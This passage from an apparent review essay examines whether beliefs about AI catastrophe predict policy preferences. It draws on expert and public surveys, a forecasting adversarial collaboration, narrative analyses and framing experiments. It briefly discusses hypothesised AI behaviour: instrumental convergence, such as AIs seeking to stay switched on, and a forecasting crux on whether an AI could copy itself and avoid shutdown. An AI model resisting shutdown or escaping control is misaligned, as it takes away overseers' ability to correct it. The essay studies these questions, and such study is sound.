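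The wider economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Thompson had noted in the spring that growth was average and unemployment below 5%. These figures count against forecasts that AI would quickly replace office workers. But they are weak evidence for either scenario over the other, because Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect slow, ordinary diffusion until shortly before strong AGI. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong critique, similarly argues that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not normal.

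By late 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had changed their emphasis more than their conclusions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the original essay covered briefly. They now call alignment one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and say that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central".

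## Whether beliefs about catastrophe predict policy preferences

Amodei's proposals changed during 2026 while his list of dangers stayed nearly the same, and the table of advocacy platforms includes groups that fear similar disasters but want different laws. These cases may not be typical. Researchers can check by surveying many people about both what they expect from AI and what they want done about it.

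### What AI experts expect, and when they want AGI

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents were asked when AGI should be built and chose from four answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

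The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. Experts who expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own wanted more caution. For example, respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. This 1.6-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of all the answers (1.32), and Field calls the link between preferred timing and views of the risk one of the strongest in the data.

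In Field's survey, experts' expectations of catastrophe were related to their preferences about when AGI should be built, but it is hard to infer from this which laws they would support. Someone who wants AGI "eventually, but not soon" might support a treaty, a licensing system or just more research. Experts' jobs could also explain both their expectations and their preferences. Safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while industry engineers, who earn their living by building AI, rated it 3.57. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

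Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. But familiarity with this idea correlated only weakly with the view that the risks are overstated (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). That correlation may also arise because worried people are more likely to read the literature. When Field gave respondents one of four short passages to read, including part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, their views barely changed.

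*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, comes closer to comparing threat models. It reports the answers of 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Across both groups, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power.

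This fits the idea that people who expect faster change worry more about AI takeover, but the respondents were allocating their own community's resources, not choosing between laws. One respondent prioritised the problems that seemed most neglected, so a low score need not mean little fear. A critic commented that the organisers had selected people with similar outlooks and that memos by prominent community members had promoted the focus on human takeover.

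### What the public fears and supports

The best measurements of public opinion on this question come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Its index of perceived risk averages four answers, about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. The index correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans, such as a ban on AI smarter than humans.

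Bullock and colleagues then estimated how strongly each belief predicted support, controlling for the other beliefs and for age, income, politics and other characteristics. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, when a belief rises by one standard deviation.

| Belief | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
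| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No significant effect |

On the survey's seven-point scales, respondents who rated the risk 1.6 points higher supported bans about one point more strongly, which is a large effect for an opinion survey. But perceived risk predicts support for a slowdown almost as well as support for a ban, so it is a much better predictor of whether people want restrictions than of which ones they want. The risk index also combines extinction with personal harm, so the same score could reflect fear of a takeover or fear of a faulty robot.

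The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Few respondents thought that AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so most supporters of a pause cannot have expected the rapid self-improvement described in many takeover scenarios. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the survey's wording may have raised support for a pause, but that would not explain why so few respondents expected such rapid progress.

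*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks. The voters considered the risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and wanted slower development. But both groups most often chose international bodies to manage the risks. Someone who sees less danger may still want international rules, perhaps because companies and their products cross borders.

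### Other explanations for the correlation

A correlation does not show whether a belief produced a preference. A person who already dislikes technology companies may want to ban their products, and then find warnings of extinction convincing because the warnings support a ban. A third factor may also produce both. If a general dislike of AI had a correlation of 0.8 with both perceived risk and support for bans, those two would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if neither affected the other, which is the figure Bullock and colleagues found. Their controls for trust and politics make this explanation less likely, but no survey measures a person's whole attitude to technology.

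Political identity may influence both beliefs about catastrophe and policy preferences. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links conservative views to a dislike of AI. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues used, conservatives were somewhat more likely to support bans but no more likely to support a slowdown. Party loyalty seems to matter less for AI than for other issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, "about the same" was a more common answer for AI regulation (24%) than for any other area. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) likewise say that AI has not yet strongly polarised advanced democracies.

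Politics may still affect which fear leads someone to a policy. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They wanted a treaty because of China, a reason that does not require belief in AI takeover.

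### Forecasters who tried to change each other's minds

If scenarios shape policy, new evidence about AI should eventually bring policy preferences closer together, but only if it changes what people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a study that tested how far expectations could converge. The study ran in April and May 2023 and was published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

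For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. One of the strongest cruxes, mentioned earlier in the Hugging Face case, was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median pair of participants had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%.

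The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or an AI that visibly sought power and did harm. Evidence about AI's near-term economic effects would do little to persuade either group.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar odds of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died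 out after humans arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) did not cover policy preferences, but a four-century disagreement about when the change will come would plausibly affect them. Someone who expects it in 2450 can let many generations of legislators learn from mistakes. Social influence may matter too, because participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The study had only 22 participants, so it cannot show how common these views are. The main test will come in 2030, when most of the forecasts can be scored.

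### Three stories about AI and the policies they exclude

Differences this deep may be easier to see in how people write about the future than in the probabilities they give. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev sort the debate into three groups by how each sees the risks, and analyse one manifesto from a prominent representative of each: MIRI for people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen for accelerationists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of AI's present harms. They compare how the texts describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course.

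They argue that each story makes some policies hard to consider:

- MIRI presents a choice between a global "off switch" and extinction, which favours central control by experts over wider democratic debate.
- Andreessen treats growth through technology and free markets as the only route to a better life, so almost any regulation looks like an obstacle.
- DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities resist, which can make reform within present institutions look futile.

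The description of MIRI fits its draft treaty, in which MIRI rejects most milder plans. The third claim is less convincing, because Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that this kind of criticism supports regulation and helped inform the EU's AI Act.

Three texts can show that a story about catastrophe fits a policy, but not how often people who believe the story want that policy. The same fear of extinction can also lead to different proposals, such as MIRI's halt and Hendrycks's plan for deterrence. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in official policy, such as the compute threshold in a 2023 American executive order. They say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and recommend interviews to find out.

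They would prefer governments to judge policies by their observable results and adjust them. This approach avoids dogma, but it assumes there will be usable warnings.

### Experiments that change what people read

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read different scenarios, which rules out prior politics as the cause of any later difference between the groups. People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. Information about AI can therefore change policy preferences, at least for a short time and on a subject much less frightening than extinction.

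Experiments on AI catastrophe have mostly measured outcomes other than policy preferences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants, that showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments measured concern, which need not lead to support for any particular law.

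For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the results are weak evidence about the public. People who agreed that reducing the risk should be a "global priority" could also have had in mind anything from research grants to a ban.

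Making a risk feel closer can raise support for one policy much more than for another. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI to write stories about their own lives in different policy futures. Compared with reading a standard story, this made two risks feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Of the two related policies, support for protecting satellites from cyberattack rose by 0.54 standard deviations, while support for science funding rose by only 0.16.

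Campaigners have used such research to choose which fears to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, asking which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. They nevertheless recommend campaigning on everyday harms, which would build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks but would not reveal their own concern about extinction.

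None of these experiments compares a sudden takeover with a gradual loss of human influence and then measures support for different policies. Hoes and Gilardi contrast future catastrophe with present harms such as bias. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" set of articles, but that set groups severe, large-scale risks together. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures perceived risk with one general question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society.

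The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two stories of equal length that end in the same loss of human control, one over a weekend and the other over 30 years, and then ask readers to choose among a treaty, licences, audits and limits on delegating decisions to AI. By a standard calculation, about 400 readers per story would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The result would apply to ordinary readers, but it might not apply to the people who draft treaties and bills, because they have usually held their views for years.
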